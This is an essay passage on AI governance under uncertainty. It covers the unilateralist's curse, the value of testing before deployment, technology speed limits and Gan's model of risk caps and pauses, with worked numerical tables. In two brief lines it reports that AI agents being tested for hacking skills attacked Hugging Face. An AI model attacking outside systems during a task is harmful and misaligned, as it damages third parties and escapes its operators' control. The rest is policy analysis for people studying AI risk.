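The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had less faith in forecasts than Karnofsky does. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that people mostly discover what is safe by trying things, and that regulators who demand proof of safety in advance also block inventions that would have made people safer. Where dangers are hard to predict, he favored strengthening a society's ability to notice harm and recover from it.

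The history of X-rays supports him to some extent. When Wilhelm Röntgen announced their discovery in 1895, some people worried that men would use them to look through women's clothes, and hardly anyone expected burns or cancer. Burns appeared within months, and users slowly learned to shield themselves, although many pioneers died. A committee that tried to list the dangers in advance would probably have listed the wrong ones.

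In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel contrasted dynamism, in which people keep inventing and competing, with stasis, in which somebody tries to keep the future stable and under control. Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, applies the contrast to AI policy in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*. She finds that some popular ideas among people who work on AI safety lean towards stasis. Her examples include licences for training the most advanced models and the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better.

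Postrel's rules for a dynamic society let people act on what they know, combine simple things in many ways and make commitments that others can enforce. They also protect criticism and let smaller groups set narrower rules of their own. Toner thinks several AI policies fit these rules, including transparency requirements, protection for whistleblowers and independent audits. She also calls differential technology development a good bet, but can't easily match it to any of the rules. That is understandable, because someone has to decide which technologies are protective before speeding them up, and Postrel would rather leave such decisions to many people.

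Trial and error fails when the first serious mistake is permanent. Suppose people run 100 experiments and each has a 1% chance of going badly wrong. If they can repair the damage, they should expect to do so about once, and they learn from it. If they can't, the chance of permanent damage is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and it is too late to use what they learn. Toner accepts this, and writes that catastrophic misuse of AI or a catastrophic failure to control it could be "game over for dynamism".

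Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys civilisation by default, and has suggested that only worldwide surveillance could protect people from it. Toner is less willing to accept such remedies. She argues that many dangerous technologies are probably dark grey, meaning that the harm they do depends on how societies handle them. Surveillance designed for a black ball would do a lot of damage in a world without one. This is a good objection to surveillance, but forecasts are still needed, since somebody has to judge how dangerous a technology is before people try it.

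Even reversible mistakes can last a long time. CFCs damaged the ozone layer for decades before anyone could detect the harm. Sometimes people know about a problem and still don't correct it. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that misuse of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, but doctors still overprescribed antibiotics for many years.

### Ask others before acting alone

Letting many people experiment also makes it more likely that one of them will do something the rest would rightly avoid, which is the unilateralist's curse again. If everyone judges a project honestly but imperfectly, the person who goes ahead tends to be the one who has overestimated its value most, much as an auction's winner tends to have overestimated the prize.

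An example with invented numbers shows how much the decision rule matters. Five funders each estimate the value of a harmful project worth −1. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2, so each funder has a 31% chance of thinking the project worthwhile. The last column gives the results for a beneficial project worth +1.

| The project goes ahead if | Chance for the harmful project | Chance for the beneficial project |
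|---|---|---|
| Any one funder likes it | 84% | 99.7% |
| A majority like it | 17% | 83% |
| The average estimate is positive | 13% | 87% |
| All five like it | 0.3% | 16% |

As Sandberg points out, the curse becomes a blessing when the project is good, but the funders have to choose the rule before they know whether it is. In this example, letting anyone go ahead gives better results than averaging only if more than about 85% of the projects that reach the funders are beneficial. So someone who thinks most safety research is harmless should want many independent funders, while someone who agrees with Habryka about human feedback should want the funders to talk to each other first.

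Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position hold back enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse, for instance by sharing their evidence or acting only when most of the others would. They also noted that the problem reverses when anyone can veto a project. If all five funders have to agree, they fail to fund the beneficial project 84% of the time.

Pooling judgements helps because independent errors tend to cancel, but it doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes. If half the variance in each funder's error came from a shared source, averaging would let the harmful project through 26% of the time instead of 13%. Refrigeration engineers polled in 1930 would have endorsed CFC-12 almost unanimously. Pooling also achieves little if someone outside the group is about to carry out the same project anyway.

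### Buy information first

A funder can sometimes pay to find out whether a project would help before deciding whether to fund it. Suppose a project has a 47% chance of gaining 1, a 28% chance of losing 2 and a 25% chance of making no difference. Its expected value is 0.47 × 1 − 0.28 × 2 = −0.09, so a funder who has to decide now should turn it down and get 0.

Now suppose that a perfect test costs 0.05. If the funder uses the test and goes ahead only when it shows that the project is beneficial, the expected value is 0.47 − 0.05 = 0.42. The test lets the funder avoid the bad outcome, though it doesn't improve the project itself.

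| What the funder does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Turns the project down | 0 |
| Goes ahead without a test | −0.09 |
| Pays for a perfect test, then decides | 0.42 |
| Pays for a test that is right 80% of the time, then decides | 0.21 |
| Goes ahead, then pays for a perfect test, but can't undo anything | −0.14 |

At a cost of 0.05, the test is worth running if it is right more than about 59% of the time, but the result has to come before the decision. If the effect shows only after people have deployed the technology and can't withdraw it, the funder pays to learn about a loss that has already happened. Testing then has no benefit, and the best choice is again to turn the project down.

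Between these extremes, the answer depends on how much of the harm people can reverse. In this example, going ahead and testing afterwards is better than doing nothing if people can undo more than a quarter of the harm. Learning from experience was reasonable for solar subsidies because governments could cut them within months, but nobody could take back the published methods for training chatbots on human feedback.

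The test itself may also be dangerous. If the funder has to build a working prototype, and there is a 50% chance that others copy it even when it proves harmful, the value of testing first falls from 0.42 to 0.14. Above a 75% chance of copying, it would be better not to test. Testing AI models for hacking skills carries a similar risk, as OpenAI discovered when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

A test is also unlikely to be perfect, because it reveals only the effects it looks for, as with the toxicity tests on CFC-12. It is therefore most useful when the funder already knows what the main danger would be.

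### Limit speed while learning

When only deployment can show whether a technology is safe, people can deploy it on a small scale first. Suppose that the project above can start at a tenth of its full scale, with a tenth of the gain or loss, and that this is enough to show whether the full project would be beneficial. The funder expands the project only if it would be. The expected value is 0.47 × 1 − 0.28 × 0.2, or about 0.41, which is nearly as high as with a perfect test in advance.

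Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) turn this idea into a rule for regulators in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. People learn by scaling it up, which risks harm they can't reverse, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. One company controls the technology and may know more than the regulator. Compared with society, the company cares less about the harm or gains more from success.

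At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in control, given what it knows, and sets that level as the limit. The company may stay below the limit without penalty but may not exceed it, and the limit changes as the regulator learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule in their model guarantees society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however strongly it leans towards risk.

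The main reason is that the regulator doesn't need to worry about a company that goes slower than the limit. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, so if it holds back, it has probably seen bad evidence or expects to learn something important soon, and society would want it to hold back too. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the rule partway through, so the company can't gain by acting as if the rule will change.

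The limit works only if the regulator learns something useful while the technology is still used on a small scale. CFCs, for example, would have passed a trial in household refrigerators. The model also has a single company, so it doesn't cover what happens if a rival abroad ignores the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 letter calling for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm. The attack on Hugging Face the following month weakened that argument. Their rule allows for such surprises better, because a regulator could respond to the attack by lowering the limit.

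### A cap on risk and a deadline

Regulators could also limit the risk directly. In 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that outside assessors might hold each leading company to at most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. It also estimated that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped. A regulator might therefore want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will never fall more than 12 months behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

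The model starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The ceiling on danger is about 5% a month for three companies together. Without any safety research, using the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times (log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8).

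Learning what the final model requires takes at least 17.2 months if a company uses all its computing power and research is as productive as Gan assumes. If research is only a fraction *a* as productive, it takes at least 17.2 / *a* months. The deadline allows 30 months, so *a* has to be at least 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57. If safety research is less productive than that, the company can't learn what it needs in time, so it can't keep both promises under any rule.

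Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Companies spend the first 12 months on safety research alone. Their computing power quadruples in that time, so they can then follow their original path with an eighth of it instead of half, and put the rest into safety. With productivity at 0.69, the risk of catastrophe under this plan is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main case. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of its value over five years. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unclear from the model whether any plan would work.

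The plan relies on lessons from weak models still applying to strong ones. If half of those lessons become useless as AI improves, the plan fails in the main case, because research would have to be slightly more productive than Gan assumes.

### How a cap can raise the risk

If safety research is weak, a cap on the monthly risk can make a catastrophe more likely overall. Companies have to slow down to stay under the cap, which prolongs the danger from having powerful models in use. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the cap delays development by 52 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, from 75% to about 95%. Spending all 70 months at a hazard of 0.0492 a month would give a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 70), or about 97%.

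The 20.1-point figure depends on how Gan makes the comparison. He resets the danger of the models so that developing AI at full speed always carries a 75% risk, however weak safety research is. If the models stay as dangerous as in the main case, full speed carries a 98% risk at a quarter of the productivity, and the cap adds only 0.7 points. At half the productivity, the cap raises the risk by 6.6 points with the reset but lowers it by 5.4 points without it. In every version, the cap badly misses the deadline when research is this weak.

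The effects of other ways to pace AI depend less on how well safety research works. The table gives the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, from 75% at full speed. Gan adjusts each rule to cause at most a year's delay, so the cap at a quarter of the productivity is looser than the one just described.

| Rule | What companies have to do | Productivity as assumed | A quarter of that |
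|---|---|---|---|
| Computing floors | Reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | −58.6 | −15.3 |
| Pause with safety research | Stop capability research for a year and use its computing power for safety | −54.8 | −20.8 |
| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety, without slowing capability research | −29.1 | −7.4 |
| Pause for customers only | Use all computing power to serve customers for a year | −12.3 | −6.4 |
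| Risk cap | Keep the monthly risk below a ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 |
| Older research models | Do AI research with models that are many months old | −6.8 | +12.1 |

The rules that move computing power into safety research early do best in both columns. The cap and the requirement to use older models cause most of their delay late, when the models are already dangerous. In this model, a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research is would therefore do better to specify how companies use their computing power than to specify a level of risk.

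The date of a pause matters less than one might expect. In the main case, the best time for a year's pause with extra safety research is at the start. If research productivity triples as AI improves and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time is about nine months in, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only about 3 points more than pausing at once. These results don't settle whether Amodei is right that a pause in 2023 would have been too early, because the model starts with AI far more capable than that year's systems.

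An early pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so companies later spend less time in the most dangerous stages. People who worry about a hardware overhang would expect the pause to raise the risk, because they think sudden advances are more dangerous. Gan assumes that each advance in capability is equally dangerous however quickly it comes.

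### Which numbers are judgements

Most of the inputs to these results are judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75% risk, the 18 months, the year's lead over a rival and a guess that strict safety assessments would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan chose other inputs himself, such as how fast computing power grows and how companies initially divide it.

The most important input is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. He gets this rate from a guess about one policy, the strict assessments. He treats them as a 12-month pause and works out how productive research would have to be to bring the risk down to 40%.

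The 75% is also much higher than many other estimates, such as the medians of 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. A lower figure wouldn't change the 0.57 or the 0.69 if the regulator tightened the cap in proportion, because both depend on how far the final model's danger exceeds the cap. The model also assumes that assessors can measure the monthly risk, which they can't yet do reliably, and that companies obey.

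In Gan's earlier model, where the regulator fixed the shares of computing power, finding out whether safety research was weak had no value. In this model, a regulator that promises a certain level of risk can keep its promise only if it knows how quickly research can reduce risk. Funders should therefore decide what kind of rule they might support before they pay for measurements.
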